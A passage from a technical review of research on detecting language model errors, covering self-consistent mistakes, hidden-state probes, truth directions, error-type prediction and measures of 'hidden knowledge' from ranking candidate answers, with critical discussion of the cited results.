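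More consistent models were also more likely to reproduce medical mistakes that doctors had validated. In the fitted statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly tripled the odds of a mistake (p = 0.036), with accuracy on a medical exam held constant. Within a single language model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). With only ten models to compare, some other difference between them could explain the result. For instance, Mancoridis and Hitzig note that they cannot fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

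### Which causes researchers have tested

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that models acquire in later supervised training. They didn't test either idea.

The misconception theory has some indirect support. *Rethinking Hallucinations* compared errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular falsehoods, with errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT. Models scored about 25–30% on both, but their answers were far more stable on TruthfulQA. For instance, GPT-NeoX-20B changed its answer under different prompts on 23% of TruthfulQA questions and 52% of Med-HALT questions. This would be expected if models learn popular myths from text. However, the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and a proper test would add a misconception to the training data or remove one.

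Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of controlled test for spurious associations, which are patterns that often hold in the training data but don't determine the answer. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, they invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, employer and other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small GPT-2-style models on biographies of these people and varied only ρ.

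Every detector, including linear probes, did worse as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the biographies to the training of an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

A surname rule that is right for nine people in ten is worth learning, but it produces the same confident answer for the tenth person, for whom it is wrong. If that person never appeared in training, the correct birth city isn't stored anywhere in the model. A probe might detect that the name is unfamiliar, but no method could recover the city. This differs from the Welsh case, but repeated sampling would not distinguish the two.

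The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open-weight models questions from the factual benchmark SimpleQA, and measured how often the names in each question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Answers were more consistent across ten samples when the names often appeared together. In the two open-weight models, most error detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations. But the researchers didn't manipulate these associations, so other properties of names that often appear together could explain the results.

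Some consistency on multiple-choice questions comes from a preference for certain option positions. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. This preference cannot explain Althoubi's own result, where the weights and prompts stay the same and only the reasoning mode changes.

The role of later training is the least settled. Althoubi's switch tests the effect of reasoning when the model answers, so it doesn't show how training changed the weights. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of reasoning paths. The study covered only correct reasoning, so it doesn't show that such training makes errors more consistent.

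### Detecting stubborn errors with noise

Liew and colleagues propose another explanation and base a detector on it. In their view, many different contexts support a well-learned fact, so small changes to the model's weights barely affect it. They think a stubborn error comes from memorising a few noisy examples, so such changes disrupt it much more easily, even though the model gives it just as confidently.

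Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity, tests this fragility without needing the correct answer:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate tool picks out the key name in the answer.
2. The method computes the gradient g, which gives the effect that a small change in each weight of the last layer would have on the model's loss for that name.
3. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the question and computes a second gradient, g′.
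4. It combines the size of the first gradient with the change in direction:

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

A high score signals an error. On the subset of questions with consistent answers, the method had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama-2-7B and 0.72 to 0.78 for Llama-3-8B, across three datasets. It beat the next best method every time, by as little as 0.005 and at most 0.12. The comparison didn't include a supervised probe like the one Tan and colleagues used. The subset also seems less strict than theirs, because semantic entropy still had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.71 on it.

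Liew and colleagues checked their explanation on 50 stubborn errors and 50 facts in Llama-3-8B. They measured fragility directly, as the largest curvature of the loss. This was 2.5 times as high on average for the errors as for the facts, and it correlated strongly with the detector's score (r = 0.855).

Other results make the explanation less certain. The theory concerns small disturbances, but at the standard setting the noise for Llama-3-8B was 14 times as large as the vectors it disturbed. On TriviaQA, the irrelevant sentence "I just drank a coffee" worked almost as well as the noise (both 0.81 after rounding). The size of g also depends on confidence, since the gradient shrinks as the probability of the answer approaches 1, so the score may partly measure small differences in confidence that remain in the subset.

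The explanation also fits poorly with the surname experiment, where consistent errors come from a rule that thousands of examples support. Liew and colleagues' reasoning implies that such a rule should be robust, so their detector might miss the errors it causes. The detector can catch at least some common errors, since it reached 0.66 to 0.70 on TruthfulQA, whose falsehoods are widespread. A model may also have memorised rare but true facts from a few examples, and Liew and colleagues acknowledge that their method may flag such facts as false.

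## Detecting mistakes and their type from hidden states

Consistent errors are the hardest to detect, but most tests of error detection mix them with occasional errors and wild guesses. On these mixed tests, a probe's success depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, on ten datasets that require quite different skills.

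| What the model has to do | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Recall facts | TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Movies |
| Find the answer in a supplied text | HotpotQA with context, Natural Questions with context |
| Use common sense about language | Winobias, Winogrande, NLI |
| Solve word problems | Math |
| Say whether a film review is positive | IMDB |

### Locating the answer in a long response

The models wrote free-form responses, as they would for an ordinary user. The researchers marked each response right or wrong, then had to find the exact answer tokens in it.

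Orgad and colleagues searched each response for the reference answer. Where it was missing, they used the short answer that Mistral-7b-instruct extracted, provided the same words occurred in the response. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models extracted the answers from their own responses 95% to 99% of the time. The researchers dropped questions without a valid extraction, because a probe could otherwise score well just by spotting responses that contain no answer.

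The text search locates most of the correct answers, while a language model locates the wrong ones. If the two methods tend to mark slightly different boundaries, the choice of token could still leak information about correctness. The search also needs the reference answer, which a detector in real use doesn't have. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes the last token of the first sentence as a low-compute substitute, because models often state the answer there.

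The probe is the logistic regression described earlier. Its input is the output of one component of a layer (the multilayer perceptron), which the network adds to the running hidden state. Preliminary tests using the full hidden state instead gave much the same results.

### Where the signal is strongest

Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position. The signal is strong immediately after the question, before the model has written anything. It weakens as the response begins, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again more modestly towards the end. Nearly all the datasets and models follow this pattern. The table gives AUCs for the two instruction-trained models.

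| Detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit over the response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Probe on the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

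For Mistral on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. Using only the exact answer's logits also improves detection, so part of the gain comes from ignoring filler words, not from the hidden states.

The score at the end of the question needs a different interpretation. All 30 responses to the Welsh question start from the same hidden state, so a probe at that point would give Caerleon and Blaenavon the same score. It can only predict how likely the model is to get the question right. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) makes this the explicit target:

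risk for question x = Σₐ P(a | x) × [1 if answer a is wrong, otherwise 0]

For the Welsh question, the 30 samples give an estimate of 29/30, or 0.97. An AUC of 0.76 before the first word suggests that much of what a probe detects on TriviaQA is how hard the question is for that model. The rise to 0.85 suggests that the answer tokens add information about the particular answer. A later section covers a more direct test of this, which is to rank several answers to the same question.

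The best layers for detecting mistakes are mostly in the middle and later parts of the network. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that the best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The exact choice made little difference. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUC of 0.941, against 0.952 for the best layer. They used ready-made right and wrong answers, which may be easier to tell apart than answers the model generates itself.

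### What the hidden states add to the output probabilities

In some of Orgad and colleagues' full results, another method matched or beat their probe, although they write that it beats the other methods "across the board". For the original Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability in the exact answer had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe. For the original Llama3-8b, both scored 0.82. On NLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the mean logit of Mistral-7b's exact answer had an AUC of 0.93, against 0.88 for the best probe.

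On TriviaQA, the probe has a clear advantage only in the instruction-trained versions. It scores about the same before and after that training (0.84 and 0.85 for Mistral), while the best output score falls from 0.85 to 0.75. This would make sense if instruction training distorts a model's output probabilities but leaves the information in its hidden states mostly intact. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the two versions give different answers and make different mistakes.

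There is also a question of fairness. A probe learns thousands of weights from labelled examples, whereas the lowest logit is a single number that involves no training. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave the output side the same advantage. They trained a classifier on the answer, its length and format, its token probabilities, the agreement among samples and the wording of the question. They then measured the gain from adding hidden states:

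gain = AUC(outputs and hidden states) − AUC(outputs alone)

On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.039, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.052. On a second task, where models recalled the official codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, the gain was only about 0.004.

The second result reflects the task more than the hidden states. The task counts a response as wrong if it contains a code that doesn't exist, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the text of the code alone gave an AUC of 0.98, so no method could have added much. The multiple-choice result is more informative. It suggests that hidden states do contain some extra information, though far less than a comparison with one weak baseline would imply.

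### Testing a probe on a different task

If a probe detects truthfulness in general, it should work on tasks it has never seen. To test this, Orgad and colleagues took the layer and token that worked best for each dataset, trained probes at that location on each of the other nine, and tested them on the original. They scored each result as

absolute AUC = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

so that a signal pointing the wrong way would still count. Most scores were above 0.5, which looks like evidence for a general signal. But this measure cannot fall below 0.5, and even a useless probe will usually land slightly above it by chance.

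The more demanding test subtracts the AUC of a simple output score, the lowest logit in the exact answer, from the probe's AUC. Most of the apparent transfer between datasets disappeared after this subtraction. For example, a probe trained on another dataset that reached 0.72 on TriviaQA (an invented figure) would be well above chance, but 0.03 below the 0.75 that Mistral-7b-instruct's logits reach alone.

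The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks that need similar skills. One group is factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies), and another is common sense (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness. They couldn't explain some results, such as transfer from TriviaQA to Math but not in the other direction.

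Beating the logit baseline is stronger evidence on the factual tasks than on the common-sense tasks. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the baseline is between 0.74 and 0.77 on the factual tasks, but only between 0.48 and 0.54 on the common-sense tasks, where almost any transfer will beat it.

The subtraction shows that a transferred probe is rarely a better detector than the logits. The two may still use different information, because detectors with similar AUCs can catch different errors. To find out, one would have to combine them and check whether detection improves, as Li and colleagues did within each task. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the transferred signal comes from information already visible in the logits, which is plausible but unproven.

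### One truth direction or many

Orgad and colleagues directed their argument partly at *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which had found that true and false statements separate along a straight line in the hidden states of LLaMA-2 models. The statements were simple, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". To check that they weren't just measuring plausibility, Marks and Tegmark included statements where the likely text is false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false.

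Marks and Tegmark's claim was more cautious than the phrase "universal truth direction" suggests. The lines for different datasets matched "often, but not always", and more so in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion one both separated in the same direction. Orgad and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so model size may explain part of the disagreement. They also studied whether a model's own answers are correct, while Marks and Tegmark supplied the statements.

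**Negation.** Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this with two directions, a general truth direction g and a second direction q that reverses under negation. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the hidden state that depends on truth is then roughly

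t·g + t·p·q

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + q. If g and q are at right angles, its score on a negated statement is

(g + q) · t(g − q) = t(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe therefore works on negations if g is longer than q, gets them backwards if q is longer, and does no better than chance if the two are equal.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports all three situations in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%, so probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost all negated statements backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. In later layers, g dominated and the probes handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing,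 not a universal property.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the number of steps a task requires can matter more than its topic. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. But a probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so the researchers cannot rule out that sentence length plays a part.

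A probe trained on only one dataset may learn that dataset's peculiarities. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA that was 82% accurate there but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where chance is 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task not used in training. They take this as evidence that a shared truthfulness signal exists.

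Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, got a more negative result with seven datasets and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but not to or from maths and biology. Performance still dropped substantially when probes were trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. Liu and colleagues may have got a different result because they used many more datasets and took most of their wrong answers from the datasets or from GPT-4, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own errors.

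In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They argue that a general direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer, because a probe trained on one task may not find it. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. But they scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each one.

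This last result is weaker evidence for universality than it appears, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain. If a model had a separate direction for each task, nearly at right angles to the others, the sum of those directions would also work on every task. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions might be such sums. Testing on tasks absent from training is more informative, and the strongest evidence for universality from such tests is still the 70% accuracy reported by Liu and colleagues.

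In November 2026, Bhandari, M R and colleagues argued in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that probes fail to transfer partly because they learn shortcuts such as the length of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the target from either the answer's length or the added word alone.

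These probes were trained only on TriviaQA, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their AUCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another question-answering set, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. The new probes beat conventional ones in five of the six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b on HaluEval, for example, the new probe's AUC was 0.74 and the conventional probe's was 0.65.

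Bhandari and colleagues say this rules out the idea that models lack a transferable signal. It does show transfer between datasets, but all three consist of short factual questions, so the signal could still be skill-specific. The new labels may not account for the whole improvement, because the conventional probes also read a different token.

The same study found that small neural networks usually beat linear probes, and concluded that a single direction misses part of the signal. The labelling scheme alone could produce this gap. Suppose the hidden state stores correctness along one direction and the added word along another. "Correct" with "True" and "wrong" with "False" both count as a match, and no weighted sum of the two directions can separate matches from mismatches. A linear probe would then fail even if correctness itself were perfectly linear. With ordinary labels, Lee and colleagues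 found that logistic regression matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) also reports positive transfer in all six directions between three question-answering datasets on Gemma 3 4B. These include BioASQ, the biology set that was isolated in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues.

However, probes can transfer poorly even between datasets with similar tasks. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a dataset that includes summaries, and tested them on HaluEval. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, 0.10 to 0.17 lower than for the summaries in RAGTruth.

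### Predicting the type of error

Orgad and colleagues next tested whether probes could predict from hidden states which of their five types a question belongs to. The probe for each type used the hidden states from the greedy answer, so it predicted the pattern across 30 sampled answers from a single response. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four models. A dash marks an unreported result.

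| Type | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.85–0.88 | – | – |
| Consistently correct | 0.81–0.88 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Consistently incorrect | 0.59–0.67 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Two competing answers | 0.61–0.68 | 0.58–0.88 | 0.57–0.79 |
| Many answers | 0.84–0.90 | – | 0.69–0.90 |

On TriviaQA, the probes predict "many answers" well but "consistently incorrect" poorly, with an AUC of 0.59 for both original models. Orgad and colleagues describe such results as well above random and conclude that the hidden states encode fine-grained information about errors.

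The high score for "many answers" doesn't require information about which answer is correct, because this type depends only on how widely the samples vary. The network computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so those states must contain at least some information about the spread of possible answers.

A single scale of confidence could also produce the whole TriviaQA pattern. Suppose the hidden states contained nothing relevant except a perfect ranking of questions, with "many answers" at the bottom, "consistently incorrect" in the middle and "consistently correct" at the top. Suppose also that these types make up 25%, 15% and 60% of the questions (invented shares). A probe could pick out the top or the bottom group with an AUC of 1. But a linear probe can only rank along the scale in one direction or the other, so for the middle group its best AUC would be

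0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71

A noisy scale would lower the figure. The scores for the two types that would fall in the middle, "consistently incorrect" and "two competing answers", are 0.59 to 0.68. The TriviaQA results can therefore be explained without the model encoding consistent error as a separate category, although a weak but specific signal for it could give the same scores. Comparing them with a probe for plain correctness, or with the output probabilities, would help to decide between these explanations, but the published tables include only the scores of the type probes.

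This result is compatible with the AUC of 0.79 that Tan and colleagues reported for self-consistent errors on TriviaQA, because their probe only had to distinguish those errors from correct answers. The probe here also had to distinguish consistent errors from other kinds of error.

The higher scores on Winobias mostly reflect ordinary error detection, so they aren't stronger evidence for the taxonomy. Each question has only two possible answers, so nearly every question that isn't consistently correct is consistently incorrect. The two probes therefore make the same distinction with the labels swapped. Their AUCs are identical on each Mistral model, at 0.83 for the original and 0.88 for the instruction-trained version.

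The Math results are harder to discount, because a model can give many different answers to a word problem. "Consistently incorrect" reached 0.85 for both Mistral models and 0.91 for the instruction-trained Llama, but only 0.69 for the original Llama. Math may differ from TriviaQA because a faulty calculation leaves traces in the working that the model writes before its answer, such as an addition where the problem calls for a subtraction, while naming the wrong town in Wales leaves no such trace. The Math test set is also small, with about 650 problems, and the rarer types would have far fewer examples.

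## Ranking candidate answers, including ones the model never produces

Detecting errors across many questions is a different test from choosing between several answers to the same question, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that the two can give different results. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still separated two answers to the same question.

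In the Welsh case, the probe chose correctly between answers to one question. To find out whether such successes are common, researchers have to repeat the comparison on many questions and check what simpler methods would have chosen.

### Choosing one of 30 sampled answers

Orgad and colleagues ran this test on three datasets. They compared the accuracy of the probe's top-scoring response with that of greedy decoding, a random choice among the 30 responses, and a majority vote. The table shows the results for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA.

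| Type of question | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| A: refuses to answer | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B2: mostly correct | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| C1: consistently incorrect, never correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2: consistently incorrect, correct at least once | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.53 |
| D: two competing answers | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
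| E1: many answers, never correct | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2: many answers, correct at least once | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

On C2 questions, the probe finds the correct answer 53% of the time, although the model mostly repeats a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still give a wrong one.

In two more of their published successes, the probe picked the right answer although the model usually gave a wrong one. One question asks who became famous for extravagant hats after her first US film musical in 1940. The model answered Betty Grable 27 times and Carmen Miranda, the correct answer, once. Another asks which French Canadian became prime minister of Canada in 1968. The model answered Jean Chrétien 21 times and Pierre Trudeau, the correct answer, 4 times. Both wrong answers fit much of the question, since Grable starred in the same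 film as Miranda and Chrétien was a later French Canadian prime minister.

The paper's main text also reports a large gain on E1 questions, but this must be a slip. None of the 30 responses to an E1 question is correct, so no method that chooses among them can pick a correct one. The tables show the gain on E2 questions.

### Finding a fair baseline

Majority vote scores 0 on C2 by definition, because the most common answer to a C2 question is wrong unless there is a tie. Almost any other method would therefore look good in comparison.

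Choosing a response at random is a fairer baseline. It is right on 15% of C2 questions, so four or five of the 30 responses are correct on average. The Welsh question, with only one correct response, is harder than usual. A probe with no information about correctness would also score about 15%, and would still beat both the majority vote and greedy decoding.

A probe could do better still by avoiding the most common answer. That answer accounts for at least half of the responses to a C2 question, so correct answers make up at least 30% of the other responses on average. Choosing at random from those other responses would score at least 0.30. On a question with only two answers, such as the Welsh one, it would succeed every time.

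The probe's 0.53 is well above the 0.30 minimum for this strategy, but the published tables don't show how far above 0.30 the strategy would really score. The B2 questions give better evidence, because a preference for uncommon answers would do very badly there. The probe scores 0.89 on them, slightly above the 0.83 for a random choice, so it must be responding to something about the answers other than how rare they are. It still picks a wrong answer on almost half of the C2 questions.

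On the B2 questions, a majority vote gets 99% right, 10 points more than the probe. Ideally, we would use the vote on B2 and the probe on C2, but without a reference answer the two types look alike: one answer dominates and others appear occasionally. Probes for the error type don't solve this, because they predict "consistently incorrect" poorly on TriviaQA. The overall figures are therefore the best guide to practical value. Overall, the probe is 4 points ahead of the vote and 8 ahead of greedy decoding.

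### Results on other models and tasks

The overall gain varies a lot. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy of greedy decoding, the majority vote and the probe, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.63, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.25, 0.49, 0.60 | 0.69, 0.62, 0.83 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.63, 0.67, 0.71 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.79 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.66, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.66, 0.84 |
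| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.69, 0.71, 0.73 | 0.89, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.75, 0.76, 0.83 |

For the original Mistral-7b, using the probe on TriviaQA is slightly worse than greedy decoding and 3 points worse than a majority vote. Averaged over the four models, the probe beats the vote by 12 points on Winobias, 8 on Math and less than 1 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the task in the Welsh example.

The C2 result for Mistral-7b-instruct is also the most favourable among the four models on TriviaQA. Choosing answers with the probe instead of at random raises that model's accuracy on C2 questions from 0.15 to 0.53, but raises the original Mistral's only from 0.20 to 0.27. The two Llama models fall in between, with increases from 0.18 to 0.35 and from 0.22 to 0.43.

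On Math, the probe raises Mistral-7b-instruct's C2 accuracy from 0.20 to 0.82. As with predicting error types, the probe may be detecting faulty working instead of a fact the model has stored. There may also be few C2 questions, since the Math test set is small and Orgad and colleagues report any type that occurs at least 30 times in it.

In a later experiment, reported in *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found no gain on generated answers. Instead of training a probe, they subtracted the mean hidden state of the wrong answers from the hidden state of the correct one for each of 50 questions, then averaged the differences to get a single direction d. They scored each new answer as d·h, where h is the answer's hidden state scaled to length 1.

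This worked well on ready-made options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, choosing the highest-scoring option was right 80% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B, against 48% for choosing the option with the highest average token probability. That baseline is weak because the four options are never shown together, whereas an ordinary multiple-choice prompt lists them all.

Armstrong and colleagues then had a model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answer was right on 35.3% of the questions, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have reached 46.7%. They blame the difference in format, since the direction came from short ARC options and the generated answers were often full sentences. The direction also came from a different dataset, so the failure doesn't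 contradict the results of a probe trained on TriviaQA responses. The researchers have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests they have become more sceptical of their results.

### Measuring knowledge by ranking pairs of answers

Choosing from 30 samples is a limited measure of what a model encodes because it can only count answers that the model sometimes produces, and because the result depends entirely on which answer ranks first. In 2025, Gekhman, Orgad and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids both problems.

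They begin with all plausible answers to a question, including different wordings of each. For the capital of France, "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are correct, while "London" and "NYC" are plausible but wrong. A scoring method S uses information from the model to give every answer a number. The researchers then pair each correct answer with each wrong one:

K = (pairs where S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

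K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and random scores give about 0.5. A second measure, K\*, is 1 when K is 1 and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over every way of phrasing the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing to limit computation.

K is closely related to AUC. The main difference is that K only compares answers to the same question. K also counts a tie as a failure, whereas AUC counts it as half a success.

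K is defined relative to a scoring method, so a model has a separate value of K for the same fact under each method. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use intermediate computations such as hidden states.

### A worked example

One question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table lists six candidate answers with their scores from Gemma-2-9B. The length-adjusted probability is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't score low merely because they contain more tokens.

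| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
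| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" outranks every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" outranks none of them, so K is 3/8. The length adjustment moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and reduces K to 2/8.

P(True) does much better. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. Still, four of the six candidates have a P(True) above 0.9, even though they name two different companies. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K\* is 1.

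The perfect score depends on a narrow lead of 0.080 for "Volvo" over 0.065 for "BMW Group". Reversing those two would lower K to 7/8 and K\* to 0. All six probe scores are also below 0.5, so the same probe, used as an ordinary true-or-false classifier, would reject every answer, including the correct ones. K\* is still perfect because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### The definition of hidden knowledge

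Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score ranks the answers better than every external one:

average K (internal score) > highest average K (any external score) + Δ

The margin Δ ensures that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05). In the Volvo example, the best external score has a K of 5/8 and the probe has 8/8. The definition applies to the average over a dataset, so a single question isn't enough to meet it.

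No experiment can fully meet the standard set by the phrase "any external score". Gekhman and colleagues tested the three in the table. They describe their result as a lower bound because there might be a better internal score than their probe. But there might also be a better external score, which would shrink the gap, so the result is a lower bound only relative to the three external scores they tested.

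### The 1,000-sample study

The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues picked these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has a single clear answer. They put about 1,700 questions to each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

For each question and model, they took these steps:

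1. They generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled 1,000 more at T = 1.
2. They added the dataset's true answer if it was missing, which was the case for 64% of questions.
3. A different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared each answer with the true one and marked it right or wrong.
4. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions where every sampled answer was correct, since these contain no pairs to rank.
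5. They scored all the answers with the three external methods and the probe, and calculated K and K\*.

Sampling produces wrong answers that are harder to tell from the right one than random names would be. If the only candidates for the Volvo question were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would look much the same. The weakness of the probability scores shows up when "BMW" is also a candidate.

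The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a high temperature. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, the probe might have learned to recognise whether the model knows the topic rather than whether an answer is right.

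Every correct example in this design is also the greedy answer, so the probe could learn a shortcut of preferring answers that the model finds likely. A probe that relied on this shortcut would rank "BMW" first in the Volvo example, so the shortcut cannot explain why the probe does better than the probabilities.

The probe might also learn facts from its training questions rather than from the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets. They also trained classifiers on the words alone and on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers scored between 49% and 51% on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%, while a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B scored 64%. Memorised facts are therefore an unlikely explanation for the probe's accuracy, although at 64%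 it still often misjudges single answers.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K\*. The probe's advantage over the best external score averaged 40%: 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma.

These percentages are relative, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%, and a weak external score makes the gap larger. Since K cannot exceed 1, Gemma's average of 57% means that its best external score had a K of at most 0.64 on at least one relation, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores. Differences between models may therefore depend as much on how weak the external scores are as on how much information the hidden states contain.

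### Correct answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so picking from the samples can't give a right one. K and K\* can still be computed because the researchers add the true answer to the candidates. To score it, they run the model on the question followed by that answer, as if the model had written it, and record the hidden state.

In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues regard this as an extreme form of hidden knowledge. They also applied a stricter test, which 7.2% of questions met on average: none of the sampled answers was correct in any wording, the true answer had a probability below 1%, and K\* was 1.

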